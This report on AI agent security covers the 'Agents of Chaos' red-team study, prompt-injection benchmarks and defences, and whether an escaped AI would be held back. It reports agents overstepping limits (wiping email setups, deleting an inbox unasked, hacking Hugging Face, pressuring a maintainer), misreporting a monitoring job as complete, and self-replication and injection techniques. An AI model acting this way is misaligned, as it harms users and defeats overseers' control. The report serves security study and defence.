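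A post written by an agent may still have been a person's idea. Ash, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, published a dramatic account on Moltbook of how it had protected a secret. The logs show that Ash's owner had asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Without them, Ash would seem to have decided on its own to tell other agents about its principles. Agents on the site also read one another's posts, so one person may be enough to start a conversation about religion among them.

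Even observers with full records can miss a person's role in what agents do. In the same study, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their alarmed owner took one of them down. The team later discovered that a person had kept the exchange going by writing to the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use the harness's scheduling features to pursue goals independently. The agents very rarely did, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead, even when told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduler partly explain this, but the pattern continued after an update fixed them. Six agents running two models are too few to show how agents behave in general, but their logs are better evidence than a million posts whose authors and instructions nobody can check.

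### "Agents of Chaos"

In a study that began in February 2026, six OpenClaw agents ran around the clock, each on its own rented virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service they shared with their owners and other people. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own standing instructions.

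Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents in whatever way they liked. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper presents eleven cases, including one that took place after the two weeks, and also describes five attempts that the agents wholly or partly resisted.

#### Failures

The agents generally did what strangers asked if the request did not look harmful. One researcher pretended to be in a hurry and persuaded Ash to send him a list of 124 emails, followed by the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Jarvis's caution depended on how the request was phrased. It refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's mail, but when the same researcher asked for the text of the emails, it sent him the number along with the owner's bank details. The owner and his details were invented.

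Agents could also mistake a stranger for their owner. A researcher changed her Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash noticed at first, because her account's user ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, without the earlier conversation, it accepted the false name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files, took a new name and gave her administrative control. In a later case, another impersonation led Ash to send a fabricated accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

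Some failures were far out of proportion to the request. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup instead and said the secret was gone. The email was still stored with the mail provider, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software. In another case, Ash published six researchers' names without permission. One of them complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the server. Its owner reversed this with a single message.

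The agents also wasted resources. Two of them exchanged messages for about an hour because a researcher had told each to reply to the other. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs that would never stop, then reported that the job was complete. About ten emails with large attachments, sent to Doug and Mira, disabled the mail server.

In one failure that involved no attacker, Quinn's answers on Hong Kong politics repeatedly broke off with an unexplained error from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Quinn's model, Kimi, and hosted it for the study. The team controlled the machine that ran Quinn's harness, but the agent still depended on its model's supplier.

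#### The editable constitution

In one case, a researcher gained lasting influence over the agent Ash without touching the machine it ran on. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on a public website, where the researcher could edit it. He later added new rules and asked Ash to follow them.

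Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It sent the agent Flux manipulative emails to make it shut down, and it removed people from the Discord server, including members of the research team. Ash also shared the constitution with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

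This attack combines a poisoned memory with a poisoned document. Once Ash had saved the link, the researcher could change Ash's instructions without changing any file on its machine. Security software that compares an agent's files before and after a task would not detect this, and restoring a backup that included the link would restore the researcher's influence. A defence would have to treat the linked page as untrusted every time the agent read it, even if the address was familiar.

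#### Attacks that failed

The agents resisted some attacks. One was sent fake system announcements, disguised text, commands written inside an image and false claims that its safety settings were off. It rejected all of them, including more than 14 variations of one approach. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed private emails, refused to alter the stored copies even though it was technically able to.

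The agents Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor controlled his accounts. They then checked by asking the Discord account that the email had called stolen, which would prove nothing if the claim were true. In another case, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Mira did, but Doug refused and warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but the team found no record of the new rule in its memory files, so a later session might well have repeated the mistake.

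### What an exploratory study can establish

One clear example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and *Agents of Chaos* provides several, with published logs. The paper states that it did not aim to estimate failure rates, and it does not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, so a reader who saw only the success would overestimate how easy the agent was to fool.

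The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what caused the failures. The model, the harness, the broad permissions and the presence of many strangers could each have contributed. Although the worst takeovers involved Ash, the study does not show that Claude is safer than Kimi, because the six agents did not face the same attacks. Separating the causes would require repeating the same attacks on agents that differ in one respect at a time, for example by testing OpenClaw with its default permissions.

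OpenClaw objects that the team disabled the software's protections and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. A later version of the paper acknowledges that the permissions went beyond the defaults and that OpenClaw's security advice warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The objection is strong for the cases on Discord but weaker for those that came through email, because an agent with one trusted owner still receives mail from anyone who knows its address. The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers but did not restrict what an agent did with its own files and accounts.

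### Exposure, compromise and harm

News reports on OpenClaw and Moltbook often didn't distinguish between three kinds of finding. A possible exposure means an attacker could have got in. A demonstrated compromise means someone got in or took control of an agent, even if only as a test. Confirmed harm requires an identifiable victim who lost something.

The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. In January 2026, an attacker hijacked that agent by hiding an instruction in the title of a report. This was the first step in a longer attack that corrupted an official Cline update and installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security, drawing on an account by the security firm grith.ai, describes no theft that followed. OpenClaw was the unwanted software in this attack, not the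 agent that was hijacked.

The second incident was an accident or a misaligned action, with no attacker involved. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway, and she had to run to the computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

| Event | Possible exposure | Demonstrated compromise | Confirmed harm |
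|---|---|---|---|
| Open OpenClaw servers | Hundreds of control pages in early 2026; about 245,000 reachable servers in a later count | Not shown by either count | None shown |
| Moltbook database | Credentials of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses | Wiz read data and changed one post | None reported |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Agents open to strangers by design | Repeated, in a research setting | Limited to the team's own files, accounts and time |
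| Cline update | Anyone could submit text to the agent | OpenClaw installed on thousands of computers | Unwanted software; no theft described |
| Yue's inbox | No attacker involved | No attacker involved | Deleted emails |
| Fake token | Abandoned account names | Fraudsters took over the names | Buyers probably lost money; no total known |

The largest numbers all measure possible exposure. The clearest loss to a named user of a self-hosted agent came from an accident, and the money was lost in a fraud that targeted people rather than agents. These cases don't show that attacks on self-hosted agents are rare, because someone who steals a password from an agent has good reason to keep quiet, and the owner may never connect a later theft with the agent.

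### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Calculating a compromise rate for OpenClaw requires the number of agents that attackers compromised over some period and the number running at the time. The second number is missing. GitHub stars count people who liked the project, including many who never installed it. The foundation says that "4.5 million new claws" appear every week, but doesn't define a claw. That pace would produce 234 million in a year, so the count presumably includes many repeated or short-lived installations. Servers reachable from the internet are easier to count, but that count leaves out every agent on a laptop behind a home router.

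The choice of denominator makes a large difference. If investigators confirmed 1,000 compromised agents, that would be about 0.4% of the 245,000 reachable servers but only 0.02% of one week's new claws. An ordinary user could not learn much about their own risk from either percentage, because the reachable servers are unusually easy to attack and most of the new claws may have run for only an hour.

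The number of compromises is just as uncertain, partly because security firms gain attention and customers by publishing flaws in famous products. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* promotes the company's AI system by reporting that it found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. Those flaws may all be real, and AISLE says it helped to fix them. But the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look, and researchers looked very hard at OpenClaw. A less popular harness may have a short list of known flaws only because fewer people have examined it.

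OpenClaw has the opposite incentive, since it benefits when reports turn out to be invalid. Its complaint that the industry "rewards disclosure, not repair" is plausible, and the 95 rejected critical reports support it as far as the maintainers' judgment can be trusted. Inflated flaw reports raise the estimated rate of compromise, while undetected thefts lower it. Because the size of each error is unknown, exaggeration in the reports doesn't justify assuming that the true rate is low.

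A usable estimate would start from a random sample of operators who agreed to let investigators examine their machines. The investigators would record each agent's version and settings, then spend several months checking for stolen credentials, altered memory files and unexplained payments.

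## Whether agents are safer inside a platform than outside it

Nobody knows how often attackers compromise hosted or self-hosted agents, so comparisons have to rely on tests and disclosed flaws. Most of this evidence does not separate the effects of the model, the harness and the surrounding services. One model may resist manipulation better than another. The harness may pause for approval at the right moment or run whatever the model proposes. The surrounding services, such as filters, monitoring and staff, may stop an attack that has got past both.

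An operator who leaves a platform for a free model and an independent harness changes the model, the harness and the filters all at once. If the new agent is easier to hijack, the operator cannot tell which change to reverse. But each can be changed separately. OpenClaw can run on a Claude model, and a company can put its own filters around an open-weight one.

### What a fair test would hold constant

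A fair test of hosting would run the same model with the same tools, permissions and mailbox inside and outside a platform. Attackers would have equal knowledge of both versions and an equal number of attempts. The testers would record how many legitimate tasks each version completed, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. They would also record the damage from each successful attack, because isolation can limit damage without lowering the attack success rate.

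Researchers could measure the effects of the model, the harness and the platform's services separately by testing every pairing of two models and two harnesses, with and without the services, for a total of eight agents. Comparing two agents that differ only in services would show what the services add for that model and harness.

The testers would also have to choose who runs the agent outside the platforms, because a hobbyist who keeps OpenClaw's default settings and a hospital with a security team could get opposite results.

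Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest equivalents are developers' trials of their own models with and without safeguards. Anthropic's trial of probes with Fable 5.1, for example, is good evidence that one service helps one model, but Anthropic sells both.

### The DeepSeek evaluation and its successor

The most striking figure in favour of the platforms comes from CAISI, which in September 2025 published a comparison of three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that even agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked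 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

A ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%, so the absolute rates matter. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. These rates make both models poor choices for an agent that reads strangers' email. Neither rate is for R1-0528, the model in the headline figure.

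CAISI's evaluation compared models. It did not test whether GPT-5 becomes easier to hijack when its harness runs on a home computer, or whether R1 becomes harder to hijack on a large platform. Operators who leave a platform also don't have to use DeepSeek. They can pay for access to a US model and run only the harness themselves, or download gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. The most useful figure for them would have been the hijacking rate for gpt-oss, but the announcement doesn't report it separately.

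Politics also shaped the presentation. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's assigned work includes comparing American models with Chinese ones. This is no reason to doubt the measured rates, but it may explain why the announcement focuses on countries and includes so little about hosting.

Ten months later, the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The agents worked in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, any of which could contain an attack. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and then tested it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

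CAISI then used an automated attacker that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This test covered one malicious task and one route of attack, with five runs. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other open-weight models.

Every agent in the GLM-5.2 evaluation used the same simple harness, so differences in harness, one of the three causes, can't explain the results. But CAISI left the US developers' safeguards on and ran the open-weight models without any, as if someone had hosted them privately without adding any. The comparison is realistic for a buyer choosing between a bare download and a commercial service. It can't show whether GLM-5.2 did worse than the US models because of its training or because it had no filters, and an operator who added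 filters might close part of the gap.

### Changing one cause at a time

Two benchmarks allow cleaner comparisons. *ClawSafety* (2026) attacked agents through installed skills, emails and web pages. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) poisoned files that agents load in every session, and counted how often this later led an agent to take the attacker's chosen action. The *AutoRedClaw* rows cover attacks on the file of standing instructions, with 30 cases for each agent.

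| Benchmark | Held constant | Changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawSafety* | OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% to 55.0% |
| *ClawSafety* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw to Nanobot, another harness | 40.0% to 48.6% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 to DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.0% to 96.7% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenClaw to Claude Code | 86.7% to 13.3% |

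Changing the harness had the largest effect. Moving Sonnet 4.5 from OpenClaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, cut the attack success rate by 73 percentage points. But the agent also completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks, down from 83.3%. Some of the added security may therefore come from the agent doing less overall.

An agent can be safer in an independent harness than in a platform's own. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested programming agents on code projects that contained planted instructions. More attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode, an independent open-source harness. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. The paper attributes the differences in baseline vulnerability to how each agent was built, but Claude Code ran a different model, so its result may be due to Sonnet rather than the harness.

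*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) shows why the better harness can depend on the attack. The researchers tested the same models on identical projects containing hostile set-up instructions, using Claude Code and then Copilot CLI, GitHub's programming agent. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gave the model a chance to act on its suspicions. Copilot CLI ran the command and reported afterwards, and in one attack this difference decided the outcome. Even without the pause, Claude Opus refused in about a third of runs, so the harness was strengthening caution the model already had. In another version, the instructions pointed to an outside website. Copilot CLI, which has built-in security instructions, flagged the unfamiliar address in all ten runs, while Claude Code flagged it in none.

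For some attacks, the choice of model hardly matters. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested four models in the same OpenClaw set-up. Their resistance varied widely when attackers tried to rewrite the files that define the agent's identity. But programs hidden inside skills led to a harmful action at least 77% of the time with every model, because the code usually ran without passing through the model's reasoning. Isolating the machine or refusing unreviewed skills would protect against such programs more than a better model would.

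### Serious flaws in the platforms' own agents

In January 2025, the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw, now known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. One email from a stranger could make Copilot collect internal files and send their contents to the attacker's server, without the recipient clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls this the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use, though researchers, not criminals, extracted the data. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, identifies it as another case of the "lethal trifecta", with the stolen data sent out inside a web address.

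Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that customers did not need to do anything. Relying on the platform left customers waiting about four months after the flaw was reported for a repair that only Microsoft could make, but it also meant that they all received the repair automatically.

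Repairs are not always complete. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days in July 2026. The four disclosures concerned Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions, according to a summary by Adversa AI.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act in websites where the user is already logged in. It has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's email, latest document or calendar. Manifold Security found that another extension could fake the click that starts one of these tasks. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it ran silently. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw. The attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable because the fault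 was in the extension, not the model.

The attack worked only if the victim had already installed a malicious extension, and the attacker could start only the fixed tasks, not write new instructions. Manifold demonstrated the forged click but did not show anyone's email reaching an attacker.

Anthropic's response is more troubling than the flaw. Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it, saying an earlier report already covered the underlying problem. Eight versions later, the same code was still in the product, and as of July 14 Anthropic had not fixed it, although the researchers said one line would be enough. Users could switch off the automatic mode and review their other extensions, but they could not add the missing line themselves, whereas the operator of an open-source harness could.

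Other firms' products have failed in similar demonstrations. In June, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safety rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity Labs hijacked the browser agents of Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft using ordinary content such as an email or a calendar invitation (Notebookcheck, *Claude, Gemini, Comet*). These demonstrations show that hosted agents can fail, but not that they fail more often than independent ones.

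### When everyone shares the same flaw

A flaw in a platform can reach every customer at once. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic had repaired another fault in Claude's Chrome extension that let a malicious website feed instructions to the assistant without the user clicking anything. The extension had more than three million users at the time, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*.

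Suppose that every agent product has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that criminals exploit against all its users. If a million people share one product, the expected number of victims is 10,000 a year, but most years would have none and a year with such a flaw would have a million. If the same people are spread evenly over 100 unrelated products, the expected number is still 10,000, and one product fails each year on average. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but a single flaw harms a million people in the first and 10,000 in the second. That difference matters more to governments and insurers than to someone choosing an assistant.

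Real platforms and small projects are not equally likely to fail, and a platform's security staff may well reduce its risk. Self-hosting also spreads the risk only if people choose different software, but OpenClaw's users share one harness, and many use the same few models.

Customers also have to trust the platform itself. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that the provider of a hosted model can change its behaviour at any time, even for a single user. An operator who runs a local copy keeps their data from the provider and can test a model that stays the same, but the copy could still contain a backdoor that tests miss.

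### OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares a self-hosted agent, OpenClaw, with a hosted one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its researchers scored both on a list of capabilities and considered the risks of each, but they did not run attacks against the agents and count how many succeeded. Trend Micro sells security software, and the article ends by recommending the company's products for the dangers it describes.

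OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent came out about equal in most categories. Both plan their own steps, need broad access to the user's accounts, and are open to indirect prompt injection. OpenClaw was at a disadvantage because it had a lasting memory, where an attacker could find months of personal information, while ChatGPT Agent usually worked within a single session.

The agents differed mainly in how they handled consequential actions. ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval before it sent an email, and it refused bank transfers altogether. OpenClaw did not require approval for individual actions once the user had granted it the permissions. OpenClaw users can also turn off sandboxing and the signature checks on plugins, according to *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

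Trend Micro concludes that OpenClaw amplifies the risks of agents without adding new kinds, and that even a flawless installation would carry some risk. Its comparison supports this, because OpenClaw and the platform differ mostly in settings that the platform enforces and OpenClaw leaves to the user. The comparison is therefore a much better guide to the security an ordinary user is likely to get than to what a skilled operator could build.

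### What an independent operator can rebuild

Rescorla says current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Much of this work does not require a large company.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, but the company ran the harness itself. An early check found 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file, and any program on another agent's machine could read that agent's stored credentials.

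Maiti's design puts each agent in a sandbox that intercepts its requests to the operating system. A separate program holds the credentials and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without having access to them. Each agent can connect only to an approved list of addresses, and the harness labels outside text as untrusted. The sandbox's overhead is small. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, and it makes reading files 20 to 40% slower.

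The paper claims to cover all eleven failures in *Agents of Chaos*. It supports this by matching each failure to a control that should prevent it, which is weaker evidence than repeating the attacks on the finished system. Maiti is also an executive at the healthcare company and runs his own technology firm, so he is judging his own work.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious. Under one of its rules, an agent that reads a sensitive file permanently loses the ability to send data out. The agent can use the internet freely until then, whereas a rule that ignored the agent's past actions would have to forbid either the file or the connection from the start.

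Such a rule would suit an agent that analyses private accounts and writes a report for its owner, but it would severely limit an email assistant, which has to read private messages and answer them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between restricting an agent's privileges and keeping it usable.

Confirmation is easier to rebuild. An independent harness can hold back a payment, a deletion or a message to a new recipient until the owner approves it on a screen the agent cannot alter. Actions the owner can undo need no approval, so the owner has fewer requests to click through. Claude for Chrome shows the value of an approval step, since by default it required the user's approval before a forged click could reach the user's mail.

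### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The research design CaMeL uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request, but not the emails or web pages, and turns that request into a small program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material and can only return information, such as the amount on an invoice. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step for forwarding mail.

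The separation does not protect the details of each action. If the program pays whatever account number the quarantined model extracts, a hostile invoice can still supply the attacker's number. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and applies policies about where it may go, a technique known as information-flow control. One policy might forbid payments to an account number that appeared only in an email.

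*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. Two other attacks succeeded without the policies because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which gave the attacker the control that CaMeL is meant to remove.

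*AutoDojo* (2026) gives figures for this trade-off. An undefended agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 50.4% of the time. In nine pairings of a model with either CaMeL or a similar design called DRIFT, no attack success rate was above 6.4%, and most were below 2%. These pairings completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of ordinary tasks, so the best did about as much work as the undefended Gemini agent and the worst did far less.

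*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It may disagree with *The LLMbda Calculus* partly because the two tests enforced different policies. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters because its planning model has to write a whole program, while an ordinary agent only picks a tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a newer design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security while remaining as useful as an undefended agent. If that result holds outside the benchmark, much of the argument about lost usefulness will be out of date.

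Agents that are well protected individually can still be vulnerable when chained together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives an example in which one agent reads a poisoned database and passes what it finds to another agent that handles email. The message loses its "untrusted" label in the handoff, so the email agent's planning model treats the attacker's text as a trusted request from its user.

Some attacks remain possible even when the defences work as designed. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill according to an attached document, the document has to determine the payment, so an attacker who controls the document can change the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent designs shared the same small group of remaining failures, including this one, and argues that these failures mark a limit of information-flow control in general. Rescorla points out that such designs also cannot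 stop text that persuades a model to write a favourable review.

### An independent assistant that reads email, browses and pays

The owner of a general assistant could use these designs to divide its work into separate jobs. To pay the plumber's invoice, the planning model would write a program that finds the latest message from the plumber's known address, has the quarantined model extract the amount, and prepares a payment to the account the owner saved last time. Nothing in the email could change the recipient. A forged invoice could still inflate the amount, so the owner would set a limit and approve each payment.

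| Job | What the operator can enforce | What the owner gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing email | The model that reads the mail has no tools | Replies and follow-up tasks need a separate request | A message misleads the summary |
| Shopping online | The browser has no access to the mailbox or saved logins | The assistant cannot consult old receipts | False reviews and fake shops |
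| Paying a known business | Saved account, spending limit, approval | Time to set up accounts and approve payments | An inflated bill below the limit |
| Paying someone new | The owner checks the account by phone first | Payment while the owner is away | A fraudster deceives the owner as well |

The division keeps most jobs from combining all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", and a hijacking in one job does not spread to the others. But it also removes much of the convenience that makes a general assistant attractive. The owner can no longer ask it to "deal with my inbox" unsupervised, because the assistant would then have to choose its next actions based on what the messages say.

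An independent operator also cannot see activity across many accounts, as a platform can. The bank partly makes up for this when the agent makes payments, but for email and browsing the operator would depend on public warnings and the model supplier's filters, if there are any.

A hosted assistant that blocks transfers and asks before sending mail is probably safer for someone who would otherwise install OpenClaw and keep its default settings, despite the flaws found in hosted assistants in 2025 and 2026. A skilled operator who uses a resistant model, isolates the machine and accepts a narrower range of tasks might match or exceed a platform's security. No published test has yet tried the same attacks on such a system and a hosted assistant.

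## Whether hostile surroundings would hold back an AI that escaped human control

Here, an AI has escaped human control if it is misaligned and keeps running on machines where neither its developer nor its operator can stop it. It would meet the same thieves, fraudsters and hostile web pages as a self-hosted agent, with no platform to filter its mail and no bank to dispute a payment for it. This hostility might hold the AI back before it did much damage.

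No single source makes this argument in full. It is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately, and it has five premises:

1. An AI without an operator needs information, money and computing from parties it cannot vet.
2. Some of those parties would try to cheat or hijack it.
3. They would often succeed.
4. Their success would stop the AI, and would not hand it to someone worse.
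5. All of this stays true as AIs improve.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is invented, but it illustrates how several plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion. Even if the argument fails, the police, the AI's former developer or a shortage of money could still stop the AI.

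### What an escaped AI would need from strangers

How much an escaped AI depends on strangers varies with what it has to copy to keep running. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an online essay, describes a kind that has little to copy. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another are only about 50 kilobytes of text, and an agent could copy them to a rented server to start a second version of itself. Its model would stay with the supplier, so every copy would need a host, access to a model and, before long, money. The essay lists odd jobs, scams, donations and trade with other agents as possible sources of income, but notes that many of agents' current attempts to fund themselves fail.

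An AI that took its model's parameters with it would not need a model supplier, but it would need much more powerful computers to run them. It might steal access to these computers instead of paying. In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on the separate skills needed for self-replication. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

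A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. The Claude agents had no access to their own parameters, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one trial it spread through three servers in different countries, one after another, with no human help after the first instruction.

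The researchers gave each server one easily exploited flaw and no defences, so the rates would presumably be lower on well-run machines. They also measured only what agents can do when told to, not whether an agent would try this unprompted.

An AI that steals computing power doesn't depend on a seller, but the machine it runs on still has an owner, who may notice the intruder, switch the machine off, or read and change the AI's files. Computers that can run the largest models are expensive and in demand, so their owners have good reason to watch them. A smaller model could hide on many more machines but would be less capable.

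The AI might also find one person to rely on. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, another online essay, argues that an AI that joined forces with a billionaire would have an advantage in seeking global power. A rich partner could supply machines and money, so the AI would need strangers much less. Without such a partner, it would depend on computers and services that other people control, whether it bought or stole them.

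### Whether others would turn on it

Stories about AI takeovers tend to follow one highly intelligent AI through a world that hardly reacts. A critic of one such story called this a "single actor world" mistake. The critic argued that by the time a general-purpose AI learned to break into computers, thousands of specialised systems would already have found the same flaws. Criminals would already control the computers that are easiest to infect, and owners would have repaired many of the rest.

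People may fix flaws more slowly than this suggests. Some stay open for years because their finders can sell them to governments instead of reporting them. The specialised systems also might not come first, since general models have overtaken specialised ones at many language tasks.

The criticism also only partly supports the reassuring argument. If rivals have already taken everything worth stealing, an escaped AI will find it hard to grow, but those rivals won't necessarily attack it.

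The malicious skills on ClawHub and the websites that tried to get small payments out of agents are better evidence of attacks. The attackers did not need to know whether an agent had an operator, so an escaped AI that installed the same skill or read the same page would face the same attack. A criminal who recognised an escaped AI might prefer it to an ordinary target, because it could not easily report the crime.

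An escaped AI's enemies might include other AIs. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay built around an imagined scenario, argues that the outcome depends on what the rogue is up against. In the scenario, humans had hurt their own chances by switching off the AIs that might have competed with it. But other AIs could also trade with the rogue or help it. The premise of hostile surroundings requires only that some of the many parties the rogue deals with would be hostile, which seems close to certain.

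### How often the attacks would work

In published tests, attack success rates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the harness and the attacker's persistence. Even a low rate matters to an AI that constantly has to interact with strangers. If each interaction carried an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal attack, the AI would survive 1,000 interactions only about 37% of the time, although few real attacks would be fatal.

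The tests also used agents that were working for a user. In *ScamWorld*, agents that paid a fraudster despite their own suspicions usually gave the user's request as the reason. An escaped AI would have no user to satisfy and might refuse to pay. A one-sentence warning about scams made those agents noticeably harder to cheat, and an AI that was hiding from humans would presumably start out more suspicious than that. But its developer would still have trained it to be helpful and follow instructions, so it could have the same weaknesses even without a user. These tests don't show which effect is larger.

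An escaped AI's own security checks may expose it to attack. It would have to inspect any software it picked up without help. AI Now, a research institute, found that attackers could turn agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against users who had asked them to assess the security of outside code. The agent has to read the code to judge it, and reading it exposes the agent to injected instructions.

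### Test agents that acted against outsiders

Several incidents in 2026 came closer than any earlier event to an AI being loose on the internet. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents in an internal test of hacking ability had gained unauthorized internet access. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

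Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity earlier, on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

On July 28, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, about 8%, an agent went beyond the task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

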